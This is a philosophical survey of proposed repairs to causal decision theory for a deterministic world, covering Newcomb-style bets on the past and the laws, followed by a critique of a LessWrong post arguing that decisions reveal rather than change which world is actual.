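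The conflict can arise even if determinism is false. An agent in a chancy world who is wrongly 90% sure of Newtonian mechanics can't hold both H and D fixed. But an agent in a deterministic world might divide its confidence among many deterministic theories without giving any of them a probability above ½. The companion result wouldn't apply to that agent, even if it were certain that one of the theories was true.

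## Repairs to causal decision theory for a determined world

Someone who wants to keep CDT after Elga's proof has to give up something, which could be the fixed past, the fixed laws, the rule that outcomes must be possible, or even the claim that Suzie and the scientist have a decision to make. A good repair should let the scientist endorse L, and most people also want it to let Suzie lower her hand. It should also preserve two-boxing, since Newcomb's problem was the main reason for adopting CDT.

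### Letting the past or the laws vary

If CDT uses the counterfactuals from Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), the scientist endorses L and Suzie lowers her hand. CDT still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because imagining another choice changes only the microscopic past and leaves the forecast, which is part of the large-scale history, as it was. Brian Hedden, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), accepts that the past or the laws can depend on an act that doesn't cause them, and argues that agents should be guided by what would happen if they acted, not by what their acts would cause. A subjectivist about causation could go further and say that what Suzie does with her hand causes the ancient state to have been as it was.

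*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* raises much the same objection to Dorr's account as Schwarz does with his example of God describing the early universe. Even if you are convinced of determinism and have excellent evidence that the universe was once in a particular state, CDT on Dorr's account permits you to publish a paper denying that it was ever in that state.

Kment brings back Suzie's problem by changing a few words of the bet. Suppose the bet is on whether the state the world was *actually* in, together with the laws, determines that she lowers her hand. The answer is then the same whichever choice she imagines making, even if the past would have been different if she had made it. Raising her hand is $9 better whatever the answer is, so CDT again recommends it.

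Dorr's defence is that it is less absurd for the exact arrangement of atoms long ago to depend on what we do than for the laws to do so, because people devote their careers to finding the laws, while hardly anyone cares about the arrangement. This is a reasonable account of how people talk, but it won't help someone who has bet on how the atoms were arranged.

The opposite approach follows Lewis and lets the laws vary. His followers deny L, raise their hands and take both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson call people who accept this advice "die-hard causalists", and concede that if the die-hards are right, CDT never needed repairing. But Simone, whose bet on the past could win her a car, knows that she can win only if the laws fail, so the die-hards have to explain why hoping for that isn't wishful thinking.

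Causal decision theorists might appeal to the Humean view of laws, on which the laws are only the best summary of everything that ever happens. People's choices are among the things that happen, and one exception falsifies an exceptionless law, so a choice could influence what the laws are, contrary to Elga's assumption. This makes the advice to deny L easier to explain but no more attractive, because a scientist who is 90% confident of L, and doesn't treat the choice as evidence about L, still expects to be wrong after denying it.

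### Keeping both fixed

The philosopher Daniel Nolan would rather give up the assumption that the imagined situation has to be possible. It seems wrong to say that the laws of physics would have been different if you had dropped a cup, and also wrong to say that the big bang would have been different. Nolan therefore evaluates such counterfactuals with *impossible worlds*, where the past and the laws determine that you hold on to the cup and you drop it anyway.

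This doesn't make every counterfactual true, because some impossible worlds are much more like ours than others. A world where the philosopher Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle resembles ours far more than one where every statement is true. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes that the closest worlds contain one local impossibility, at the moment of choice, and are otherwise as normal as possible.

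If L is true, it stays true when the scientist imagines denying it, so denying it would be a mistake. Endorsing L is worth 0.9 and denying it is worth 0.1. The proposal also avoids Elga's proof, which assumes zero probability for worlds where H and D are both true and you don't raise your hand. The proposal lets these impossible worlds have some probability, so a causal decision theorist can endorse D in one case and keep their hand down in the other, as Elga wanted.

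In *Causal Counterfactuals Without Miracles or Backtracking* (2022), Gallow also aims to leave the laws and the early universe unchanged. Gallow bases the semantics on causal models, which represent which facts depend directly on which others. In 2014, Schwarz had suggested something close to the impossible-worlds proposal, but worried about how to assign a value to a contradictory outcome.

A theory that keeps both fixed also counts winnings that are impossible to get, so it still recommends that Suzie raise her hand. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* gives a starker example, in which you are offered a bet that you will decline that same bet. The bet pays $100 if you decline it and costs you $10 if you take it, but you get nothing unless you take it. Suppose you rarely gamble and are 80% sure that you will decline. CDT keeps that probability fixed, so it values the bet at 0.8 × $100 −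 0.2 × $10 = $78 and recommends taking it, although nobody who takes it can win.

The paper also offers a way to endorse L without impossible worlds. A scientist who endorses L may be making a claim about the actual world. If she had denied L, a miracle would have occurred, but her denial would still have been about the actual world, where L is true. A critic can insist that the bet is about whichever world the scientist would be in. The paper replies that this bet isn't a coherent decision, because the facts that determine each act's outcome would change with the act.

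### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson let Suzie ignore the $10. Their *selective causal decision theory* starts from the usual table of acts and dependency hypotheses, and crosses out any combination that the agent is certain would violate the laws. The agent then adjusts its probabilities separately for each act:

U(A) = Σ P(K | not X) × U(A & K)

X is the claim that one of the hypotheses crossed out for A is true. Ordinary CDT can exclude a whole column of the table only by giving it probability 0, but this rule can exclude a single cell.

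If P is true, Suzie can't lawfully raise her hand, so raising it is worth −$1. If P is false, she can't lawfully lower it, so lowering it is worth $1. She should therefore lower it. By the same rule, Simone's bet is worth −$10, no matter how confident she is about the past.

The rule is also useful when the laws exclude only some of the options in each state. In this example, each state determines that the agent does not take one of the three options:

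| | State 1 (not A) | State 2 (not B) | State 3 (not C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Option C | $10 | $10 | $0 |

CDT recommends A to an agent who thinks State 1 is likely enough, though nobody who takes A ever gets the $100. Under the selective rule, A is worth $0, and B and C are worth $10 each.

Sandgren and Williamson's proposal can look the same as evidential decision theory, because Suzie ignores the $10 only if she knows that raising her hand rules out P. They answer that she ignores it because trying to get it is futile, not because raising her hand would be bad news. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes and finding the million is unlikely but would not break a law of nature, so that outcome stays in the decision table and the agent takes both boxes.

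Toby Solomon has objected that excluding outcomes puts in doubt the view that agents should always take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent is certain that the laws guarantee a correct forecast. The rule then excludes $1,001,000 for two-boxers and $0 for one-boxers, leaving $1,000 against $1,000,000, so the agent should take one box. Ahmed has argued that the problem extends to other predictors, since any predictor can be described as a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. Sandgren and Williamson reply that "the predictor is right" isn't a dependency hypothesis, because the agent's choice affects whether it is true. This blocks Ahmed's extension, but they still have to give up two-boxing when the agent is certain that the laws guarantee a correct forecast.

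These repairs leave open how sure an agent must be before it excludes an outcome. If the standard is certainty, then someone who is 99% sure that the laws rule out winning $10 should still raise their hand. If the standard is high confidence, they should lower their hand, but then a tiny change in confidence can reverse the advice. A third possibility is that the agent must *know* that the outcome would break the laws.

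The selective rule doesn't help the scientist, who doesn't know which conclusion L determines and so can't exclude anything. With Lewis's counterfactuals, the advice is still to deny L. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* therefore combines the rule with impossible worlds, or with the reading on which L is about this world. The scientist then endorses L, and Suzie lowers her hand. If a physicist tells the scientist that L determines that they won't endorse it, endorsing L is worth 0 and denying it is worth 0.1, so denying it becomes better.

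Kment objects that needing two separate repairs for such similar problems suggests that something is wrong, and describes a case in which the two repairs fail even when combined. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. Suzie wins $1 by raising her hand if P is true or the coin landed heads, and wins $1 by lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises it, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, which is more likely.

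But winning and losing are both compatible with the laws whether or not Suzie raises her hand. By Kment's calculation, the selective rule therefore excludes neither, and raising her hand comes out ahead by 0.4. Listing P and the coin as separate states would fix this, since Suzie could then exclude P when she imagines raising her hand. However, Sandgren and Williamson define states to be no finer than necessary to specify what each act leads to.

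### Assuming that the option is possible

Kment thinks causal decision theorists have misunderstood why causation matters. Suppose you and Mary each have a button, and the first press today will make the world better tomorrow. You are certain that Mary will press hers tonight. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but you have no reason to, since it will happen anyway and you don't care who causes it. This counts against the causal-influence claim, because the fact that your choice would cause a good outcome gives you no reason to make it.

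On Kment's view, causation matters because it separates the facts an agent has to accept from the facts it can do something about. The agent should accept everything its decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws, and ask which option is best given those facts. An option that those facts rule out has no value to compare. So the agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that the facts allow it:

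U(A) = Σ P(B | A is possible) × U(A & B)

Each B is a complete hypothesis about the facts that the decision doesn't affect, and "A is possible" means that those facts are compatible with A.

Suzie is certain of determinism, so she knows that raising her hand is possible only if the past and the laws determine that she raises it. In that case P is false, and raising is worth −$1. Lowering is possible only if P is true, so lowering is worth $1.

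The scientist's sums are more interesting, because the scientist isn't certain of determinism. Take the earlier figures, and suppose that if L is false, nothing settles the choice in advance:

| | Probability | Is endorsing possible? | Is denying possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and determines that you endorse it | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| L is true and determines that you deny it | 0.45 | No | Yes |
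| L is false | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |

To evaluate endorsing L, you drop the middle row. The other two have a total probability of 0.55, and L is true in 0.45 of that, so endorsing is worth 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. To evaluate denying L, you drop the top row, and denying is worth 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.18. With Lewis's counterfactuals, endorsing was worth 0.45 and denying was worth 0.55.

Kment's rule doesn't always favour the likelier theory. If the top row has a probability of 0.1, the middle row 0.6 and the bottom row 0.3, you are 70% confident of L, but endorsing it is worth 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and denying it is worth 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. Someone who only wants the scientist to write down what the evidence supports may disagree.

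The rule gives the same values as EDT if the agent is certain that facts outside its influence settle its choice, and the same values as CDT if the agent is certain that they don't. If the agent is uncertain, an option's value is a weighted average of its EDT and CDT values. In Newcomb's problem, a convinced determinist takes one box and a convinced indeterminist takes both.

Critics find the change too abrupt. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. As long as you are certain that your choice is a matter of chance, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, even if you think one choice has a 99.99% chance. If you become certain that the past and the laws of nature determine your choice, the values become $990,000 and $11,000. Kment answers that this jump is unsurprising once we accept that each option should be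 evaluated on the assumption that it is possible, because when you are certain that your choice is determined, you can infer a lot about the box from that assumption.

Most people are unsure whether their choices are determined, and for them Kment's rule is much closer to EDT than "weighted average" suggests. Suppose you are equally likely to take one box or both, and you give a 1% probability to your choice being determined. One-boxing is then worth about $502,500 and two-boxing about $498,500. With these figures, one-boxing is better whenever that probability is above roughly 0.2%. A convinced determinist would also follow EDT in the smoking lesion problem and, on the standard reading, give up smoking for no medical benefit. This is a serious drawback in a theory meant to preserve what was right about CDT.

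### Changing the question or the probabilities

McNamara keeps CDT's formula and argues that context determines what an agent should hold fixed when imagining another choice. People already interpret counterfactuals this way. "If Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons" can be true in a conversation about modern weapons, while "he would have used catapults" can be true in one about Roman weapons. McNamara represents a context by the question at issue, and requires the answer to that question to stay the same when we imagine the other choice.

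The scientist's question is whether L is true, so L stays fixed and endorsing it is worth 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent takes both boxes. Suzie's case is harder because it raises two questions. Suppose her bet is about a particular ancient state, Q, and she is almost certain that L is true. She knows that Q and L together determine that she lowers her hand, and that if Q is false, L determines that she raises it. One question is whether Q is true, which gives the usual table. The other gives this one:

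| | L is true | L is false, Q is true | L is false, Q is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | $1 | −$10 |

Both tables describe Suzie's bet accurately, but raising her hand is better in every column of the first and worse in the most likely column of the second. She can't hold the answers to both questions fixed while imagining the other choice. McNamara proposes holding neither fixed. The probabilities of the counterfactuals then equal the ordinary conditional probabilities, so CDT gives the same values as EDT, about $1 for lowering her hand and about −$1 for raising it.

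One could apply the same method to Newcomb's problem by asking whether the predictor is right, which would favour one-boxing. McNamara excludes that question because its answer isn't causally independent of the choice, and because holding the answer fixed would mean letting the past vary. But holding L fixed in Suzie's second table also lets the past vary, since Q is then true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. The only remaining difference is that L is independent of her choice, and a causal decision theorist who wants to hold the past fixed may not find that sufficient.

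Fusco instead questions Elga's assumption that the agent has the same probabilities in both cases. In one of her examples, you can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast you would go. If you are 75% sure you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But as you ride towards Secaucus, you become more confident that the money is there, and by the time you arrive, you think you made the better choice. Thinking about the prizes can change what you expect to do, which changes what you believe about the forecast.

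Fusco treats the laws as a predictor of this kind. An agent who learns that it can bet on D may become confident that it will raise its hand, while an agent offered the prizes in Newcomb on the past may become confident that it won't. The two agents start with the same probabilities but have different ones when they act, so the proof doesn't rule out endorsing D in the first case and keeping one's hand down in the second.

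If someone offers both bets at once, you face a third problem with its own payoffs. Suppose keeping your hand down earns you $1,000 for certain, and you also win a prize for being right about D. If the prize is $2,000, you can raise your hand and end up confident that you chose well. If the prize is $100, you should keep your hand down.

However, the shift in probabilities isn't enough to produce both verdicts. With Lewis's counterfactuals, denying D is better no matter how confident you are that you will endorse it, and with Dorr's, raising your hand is better in Newcomb on the past no matter how confident you are that you won't. So Fusco's reply needs a way of imagining other choices that is different from both, and she deliberately says very little about what it would be. Her argument exposes a gap in Elga's, but it isn't yet a complete repair. Suzie also still raises her hand on Fusco's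 view, for the same reason that a two-boxer takes both boxes.

### Denying that there is a decision

Jordan Howard Sobel defended the reply that CDT doesn't apply to agents in cases like Suzie's because they have no decision to make. They know that only one act is compatible with the facts, so they can't consistently regard both as open. But as Sandgren and Williamson point out, a determinist believes this about every choice. If Sobel is right, a determinist has no decision to make even about whether to carry an umbrella.

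Joyce's version, from a 2016 review of Ahmed's work, avoids this result. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to consider whether it will rain, and rain doesn't determine what they do. Suzie has to consider states that determine what she does, because her winnings depend on them. She is trying to find out what she will do rather than choosing. If an agent is unsure about determinism, Joyce recommends that it consider only the possibility that its choice is still open.

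It is odd that caring about a proposition could mean that someone has no decision to make. Sandgren and Williamson also describe a bet offered to Barbara and Ian, who both believe that the facts determine what they do. Barbara's beliefs about the past and the laws imply that the bet loses $100, and Ian's imply that it wins $200. It seems obvious that Ian should bet and Barbara shouldn't, but a theory on which neither of them faces a decision can't give that advice.

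Kment tests the advice for agents who are unsure about determinism with these payoffs:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

Suppose you are almost certain that determinism is true. If you consider only the second column, you should bet against it, risking a million dollars to gain one. Few people would do this. By the same reasoning, the scientist should ignore the possibility that L is true, and then deny L.

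Fusco has some sympathy for Joyce's position. On her account, an agent can become confident in either option at will, even if one of them is objectively impossible. Fusco would also doubt that an agent who couldn't do this was facing a decision.

### What the repairs recommend

| | Bet on the laws | Bet on the past | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorr: let the past vary | Endorse L | Lower | Both boxes |
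| Lewis: let the laws vary | Deny L | Raise | Both boxes |
| Nolan: allow impossible worlds | Endorse L | Raise | Both boxes |
| Sandgren and Williamson: exclude unlawful outcomes | Deny L | Lower | Both boxes, unless the laws guarantee the forecast |
| Unlawful outcomes excluded, with impossible worlds | Endorse L | Lower | Both boxes, unless the laws guarantee the forecast |
| Kment: assume the option is possible | Usually endorse L | Lower | Depends on belief in determinism |
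| McNamara: let context decide | Endorse L | Lower | Both boxes |
| Fusco: let the prizes change the probabilities | Endorse L | Raise | Both boxes |
| Joyce: no decision if the choice is determined | Deny L | No decision | Both boxes |

The repairs under which Suzie should lower her hand differ in how they treat counterfactuals, causes and context, but all of them allow her to give little or no weight to the $10 she knows she won't win. EDT also has her give it little or no weight and lower her hand. The repairs under which she should raise her hand require her to count the $10 because she can't influence P.

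All the repairs recommend two-boxing to an agent who is certain that nothing outside its influence determines its choice, because such an agent can hold both the past and the laws fixed.

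## Whether a decision changes the world or reveals which world is actual

Most of these repairs assume that a choice makes a difference, but they disagree about what else would differ along with it. Someone convinced of determinism might conclude that choices make no difference, and that what feels like deciding is finding out which world is actual. *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), a post by shminux on the forum LessWrong, defends this conclusion. It also proposes solving hard decision problems with a simple method, listing the possible worlds and comparing how good they are. The method gives attractive answers in several well-known cases, but it relies on assumptions that the argument doesn't supply.

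### A steering wheel attached to nothing

The argument has four steps:

1. Physics leaves no room for "metaphysical free will", a magical ability to change the world just by deciding to.
2. People are therefore automata, perhaps partly random ones, who think of themselves as agents with free choices.
3. Such an automaton runs an algorithm that predicts what will happen, and it updates its predictions as it observes more. People experience some of these predictions as choices.
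4. So making a decision means learning which possible world is actual, and doesn't change anything.

The post compares people to passengers in an invisible car. They watch new landscapes appear and update their maps while turning a steering wheel that isn't attached to any wheels.

The first step is easy to accept because it rules out little. CDT requires choices to be causes, but they don't have to be magic, and a sorting machine causes things to happen even if it could make only one movement. One commenter pointed out that real steering wheels steer real cars, and that people ask what a driverless car saw and decided when it crashed without anyone thinking this commits them to magic.

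The fourth step has a further gap, because an event can both convey information and have effects. When a jury announces a guilty verdict, everyone in court learns the decision, and the defendant goes to prison as a result. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt the open-alternatives claim, at least in its strict sense, but not the causal-influence claim.

Someone could use the method of listing worlds without accepting the argument. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem has only two possible worlds, one where you one-box and have $1,000,000 and one where you two-box and have $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, there are four worlds, and averaging the payoffs for each choice, weighted by probability, gives EDT's figures of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

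The psychological twins reason alike, so their problem also has only two possible worlds, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. They are much richer in the first. The usual statement of the problem adds that their decisions are causally independent, which shminux dismisses as "meaningless verbal fluff". *Can you control the past?* agrees that CDT gets deterministic twins wrong, but concludes that the agent does have control, of a very strange kind.

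A CDT agent considers the outcome in which it defects against a cooperating twin, even though it doesn't expect that to happen, so that it can compare what it gets with what it would otherwise have got. Leaving that outcome off the list of outcomes rules out the comparison, so shminux needs an argument against making it.

### Roads that were separate all along

Ahmed, who devised Suzie's bet on the past, has a similar picture but thinks agents do choose. In *Evidence, decision and causality* (2014), he says it is misleading to think of a decision as a fork in a road. Agents choose between roads that "were separate all along", because the worlds they might live in already differ in the past. These differences are usually microscopic and nobody cares about them, but Suzie does because she has bet on them. On this picture, she chooses between a world where P was always true and one where it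 was always false.

Ahmed's book defends EDT, which tells you to take the road you would be happiest to learn you were on. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain that this can seem natural because, to know how much utility an act would bring, you only want to consider worlds where you perform it. For shminux, by contrast, the traveller discovers which road they are on but never picks one.

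*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* raises an objection to Dorr's version of CDT that also applies to Ahmed's roads. Suppose nobody has offered you a bet, but you strongly wish that the ancient past determined that you would lower your hand. You also enjoy raising it. On Ahmed's picture, you should lower it. Schwarz asks what is good about this act, since nothing good will result from it and you will miss the pleasure of raising your hand. An evidentialist can answer that you would rather be on the road where you lower your hand. That is a good reason if choosing means picking a road, but not if it means improving the road you are already on.

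### The hitchhiker at the cash machine

An agent who compares possible worlds also has to decide whether to include those it already knows aren't actual. This question comes up in *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, but not in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent learns nothing relevant before choosing.

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride into the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The problem doesn't specify how often the driver mistakes an honest promise for a lie, and shminux assumes that this never happens:

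| | Gets a ride | Left in the desert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | −$1,000 (100%) | (0%) | −$1,000 |
| Agent who would not pay | $0 (1%) | −$1,000,000 (99%) | −$990,000 |

Agents who would pay do far better, and shminux concludes that this is essentially Newcomb's problem. But the agent decides whether to pay after reaching the city, when it already knows that it isn't in a world where it died in the desert. In the remaining worlds, paying leaves it $1,000 poorer than refusing. An agent that followed EDT or CDT at the cash machine would therefore keep the money, and so would one that listed only the worlds compatible with what it had learned.

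The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full. The post concedes that taking both makes sense for someone who sees two full boxes, but points out that people who would do so almost never find both full. This is a good reason to want to be a one-boxer before the predictor acts, but it doesn't identify what someone who already sees the million still has to learn.

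### The termite letter

In *XOR blackmail*, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, listing worlds and EDT give opposite advice. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. You then receive the letter, which says the predictor sent it because exactly one of two things is true (an "exclusive or", or XOR): either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay.

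If you pay, you can infer that you have no termites, so you lose only $1,000. If you refuse, you can infer that you do have them, so you lose $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't get rid of termites, and FDT also recommends refusing.

To list the worlds, let *p* be the chance of termites, and suppose that the predictor is never wrong:

| | Termites (*p*) | No termites (1 − *p*) | Average |
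|---|---|---|---|
| Person who would pay | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000*p* − $1,000(1 − *p*) |
| Person who would refuse | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 | −$1,000,000*p* |

Refusing is better by $1,000(1 − *p*). If *p* is 1%, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000.

But you receive a letter in only two of the four worlds. In one you pay and have no termites, and in the other you refuse and have them. If you list only those two, paying is better, which is the EDT answer. Refusing is better in the full table because it includes worlds where no letter comes, and you know you aren't in one of those.

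The method therefore compares types of people before the letter arrives and selects a *policy*, a rule for responding to whatever the agent might see. shminux comes close to acknowledging this by complaining that asking what to do after the letter has arrived "turns the problem on its head". But if deciding means learning which world is actual, it is odd to ignore what the agent has already learned. In the comments, the researcher Jessica Taylor described the method as a variant of *updateless decision theory*, which selects policies without first updating on the agent's observations.

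Yudkowsky and Soares are more explicit about what their advice assumes. Suppose someone with termites gets the letter and refuses to pay. A CDT agent would say that if they had paid, the letter would still have come, the house would still have had termites, and the money would have been wasted. An FDT agent would say that if they had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and not sent the letter. shminux wants to avoid such counterfactuals, but the table depends on them too. Someone who never gets a letter never pays or refuses, so they count as "a person who would refuse" only because of what they would have done if they had received one.

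### The absent-minded driver

A list of worlds can also leave out the best policy. Suppose a driver's route has two intersections that look identical, and at the second the driver won't remember whether they have already passed the first. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second 4, and driving past both 1. shminux lists three possible worlds, with utilities of 0, 4 and 1, and says that we learn which one the driver lives in by observing the driver.

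The driver can't simply choose the world worth 4. Because the intersections look the same, a driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Leaving the decision to chance is better. If the driver continues with probability *q* at each intersection, the expected utility is:

4*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*² = 4*q* − 3*q*²

| Probability of continuing | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
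| Expected utility | 0 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1 |

The driver's highest possible expected payoff is 4/3, which they get by continuing with probability 2/3. They could do this by rolling a die at each intersection and exiting on a one or a two.

The list of destinations doesn't include this option because it is a way of dividing probability among them. In the comments, shminux allows for players who randomize, so the method could be extended to find the 4/3 payoff. But that would first require asking which policies the driver could adopt, which is a question about options, not about which world is actual.

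### Which worlds to list

Taylor asked how to turn a description of a decision problem into a list of possible worlds. shminux answered that "I am a one-boxer" and "I am a two-boxer" are both possible, and that you learn which is true by watching yourself work through the problem. This describes what happens, but doesn't help someone who wants to use the list to decide. Taylor added that the procedure would have to handle an agent's uncertainty about logical facts, such as a distant digit of pi, which is itself an unsolved problem.

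Even a complete list of possible worlds doesn't determine their probabilities. shminux lists eight worlds for the smoking lesion problem and concludes that people who smoke have a higher expected utility, which is correct if smokers and abstainers are equally likely to have the lesion. But if 60% of smokers and 40% of abstainers have it, smokers avoid cancer 40.2% of the time and abstainers 59.8%. That difference is worth $196,000, far more than the $1,000 value of smoking. The list doesn't resolve whether an agent should let its own choice affect the probability it assigns to the lesion, which is where EDT and CDT disagree.

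Taylor also described a game that causes trouble when both players use the method. Each player picks 0 or 1, and picking 1 costs that player a point but gives the other player much more. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 0 | 0, 0 | 9, −1 |
| Player 1 picks 1 | −1, 10 | 8, 9 |

To find out what will happen if they pick 0, player 1 has to simulate player 2, who has to simulate player 1, and so on without end. Taylor made the payoffs unequal so that the players couldn't avoid this regress by assuming they were in the same position.

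shminux replied that listing worlds doesn't require simulating anybody. There are four possible worlds, and an observer can assign probabilities to them after learning what sort of players these are. This avoids the endless simulation, but a player who is trying to choose still needs those probabilities.

The reply includes all four worlds for this game, whereas for the twins shminux left out the worlds where they act differently from each other. Whether to include those worlds depends on how closely one player's reasoning matches the other's, so anyone using the method must settle that before listing the worlds.

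### What the advice is for

During this exchange, shminux wrote, "I am not proposing a decision theory." Shminux argued that making decisions requires a freedom nobody has, so the method only describes how much utility each possible world contains for an observer. Taylor replied that the two of them were interested in different problems, since Taylor was looking for algorithms that make good decisions.

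Readers understandably took the post as advice. In it, shminux wrote that twins who had read it would probably have the sense to cooperate, and added in the comments that treating decisions as learning is more useful for making good decisions than treating them as changing the world. When another commenter asked whether these were recommendations, shminux answered that it only feels like recommending, and that there is no physical basis for thinking that anyone picks a world.

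Advice can still be useful if determinism is true. Reading the post might be one of the causes of a twin's decision to cooperate, and that decision might be one of the causes of the twin's winnings. But this defense of the advice accepts the claim that decisions causally influence what happens, because learning to make better decisions wouldn't change anything if decisions had no effects.

The post also claims that listing worlds protects an agent from predictors who punish people for using a particular decision theory. A commenter answered with a predictor who asks people to press one of two buttons and pays $1,000,000 to anyone who presses the one it doesn't expect a world-lister to press. The world-lister never gets the money, while someone who chooses at random gets it half the time. shminux replied to examples like this that the better outcome isn't a possible world for the world-lister.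 But a two-boxer facing a perfect predictor can say the same about getting the million, so the reply makes it hard to criticize two-boxers for ending up poorer.

### Whether the alternatives are real

Some commenters objected to shminux's denial that alternatives are real. shminux prefers not to talk about what exists and recommends replacing "true" with "useful" and "exist" with "usefully modeled as". One commenter replied that "there are no real counterfactuals" is still a claim about reality. If usefulness is the test, counterfactuals should pass it, because the post's method is to compare worlds, most of which never happen.

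A decision can reveal which world is actual only if one of them is, so the argument depends on the external-world claim. Someone who thinks there are only models, as shminux sometimes suggests, can't also hold that deciding tells us which world we live in.

The same commenter argued that if physics is indeterministic, events that happened might not have, and that this possibility is a real alternative. shminux replied that when a random event in the brain determines the outcome, the person hasn't chosen that outcome. Probabilistic laws allow more than one future, but they don't give the agent any control over which one occurs. Indeterminism could therefore make the claim that alternatives are open true without making choices any more worthwhile.

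Taylor's post *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a related view, *counterfactual nonrealism*, that does include a way of choosing. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if you had acted differently. But before you act, you don't know what you will do, so you can work out what follows from doing A and from doing B, and choose on that basis. Once you know which action you will take, you no longer have alternatives to compare.

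Taylor held this view for a time, but came to see it as too relative to the agent's point of view. An observer with more computing power may already know what you will do and so have ruled out options that are still open to you, which makes it hard for the observer to say whether you chose well. An agent that becomes sure of its action too early can also fall into the five-and-ten problem, where it takes $5 instead of $10 because it has proved that it will take the $5.

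### Choosing as a determined process

*Compatibilists* think people can make real choices even if determinism is true. Many of them would agree with shminux that an algorithm produces our decisions, but deny that this makes us passengers. A chess program compares many moves and plays the one it rates highest. One commenter on shminux's post observed that we can know how such a program works and still find it useful to think of it as trying to win, especially if it plays better than we do.

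Ebtekar and Hutter (2024) describe human choice similarly in *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps*. Human brains evolved to model several available actions, estimate their outcomes, and perform the action with the most desirable outcome. The other actions never happen, so this process is consistent with determinism. But imagining them helps produce the decision, unlike turning the passenger's wheel, which has no effect on where the car goes.

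This doesn't yet explain which of the imagined actions are real options. Schwarz says a decision is available to an agent if the agent would make it under some possible variation in its beliefs and desires. He leaves open what counts as a possible variation, and asks whether wanting to touch a spider is one for someone with a severe fear of spiders.

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) doubts that a compatibilist can define ability by what would happen if an agent tried, because an obsession might make someone incapable of trying to do anything else. It could still be true that they would succeed if they tried, but most people wouldn't say they could have acted differently. List therefore thinks free will requires acting otherwise to be really possible, and argues that determinism allows this.

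### Two levels of description

Taylor suggested a small model of how this could work. A low-level state *l* describes the world in complete physical detail, and a deterministic law *t*ₗ takes each low-level state to exactly one successor. A high-level state describes the same world in everyday terms, and a law *t*ₕ gives the set of high-level states that might come next. The function *f* takes each low-level state to the high-level state it belongs to. The two descriptions are compatible if, for every low-level state *l*:

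*f*(*t*ₗ(*l*)) ∈ *t*ₕ(*f*(*l*))

In words, what actually happens next must be among the things that the high-level description allows.

For example, a hiker at a junction might be in either of two physical states that differ only in the details of the hiker's brain. Physics allows only the left path from one state and only the right path from the other. The high-level description "at the junction" fits both states, so it leaves both paths open. Taylor is comfortable calling high-level states real in an important sense, and thinks they can cause other high-level states without interfering with the physics.

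shminux accepted most of this and compared it to thermodynamics, which describes gases without mentioning molecules. shminux's remaining objection was to the idea that one physical state could lead to several high-level states, which Taylor also rejects. By this point, they disagreed about little more than whether to call the high-level alternatives real.

The compatibility condition is easy to meet. A high-level law that lets anything follow anything is compatible with every physical law, but it would allow the hiker to be on the moon a second later. So meeting the condition isn't enough to show that the hiker has two real options, because the high-level description also has to be good.

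List argues that we are right to describe people at the level of agents, because our best theories of human behaviour describe them as choosing among several possible actions. An action is *agentially possible* if it is compatible with the history of the agent and its surroundings as described at this level, even if the complete physical history rules it out. In *Free will, determinism, and chance*, List calls this view "compatibilist libertarianism" because it requires indeterminism at the level of agents but not at the level of physics. He accepts that new scientific discoveries could refute it.

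Birch (2020) argues in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument* that List's definition assumes what List needs to prove. Opponents of compatibilism think the physical past limits what people can do, and the definition ignores that past. Birch proposes that a future is possible for an agent only if it is also physically possible. The initial state of the universe, the laws, and the way physical facts fix facts about agents together entail what the agent does. If the agent can't make any of these different, the agent can't do otherwise.

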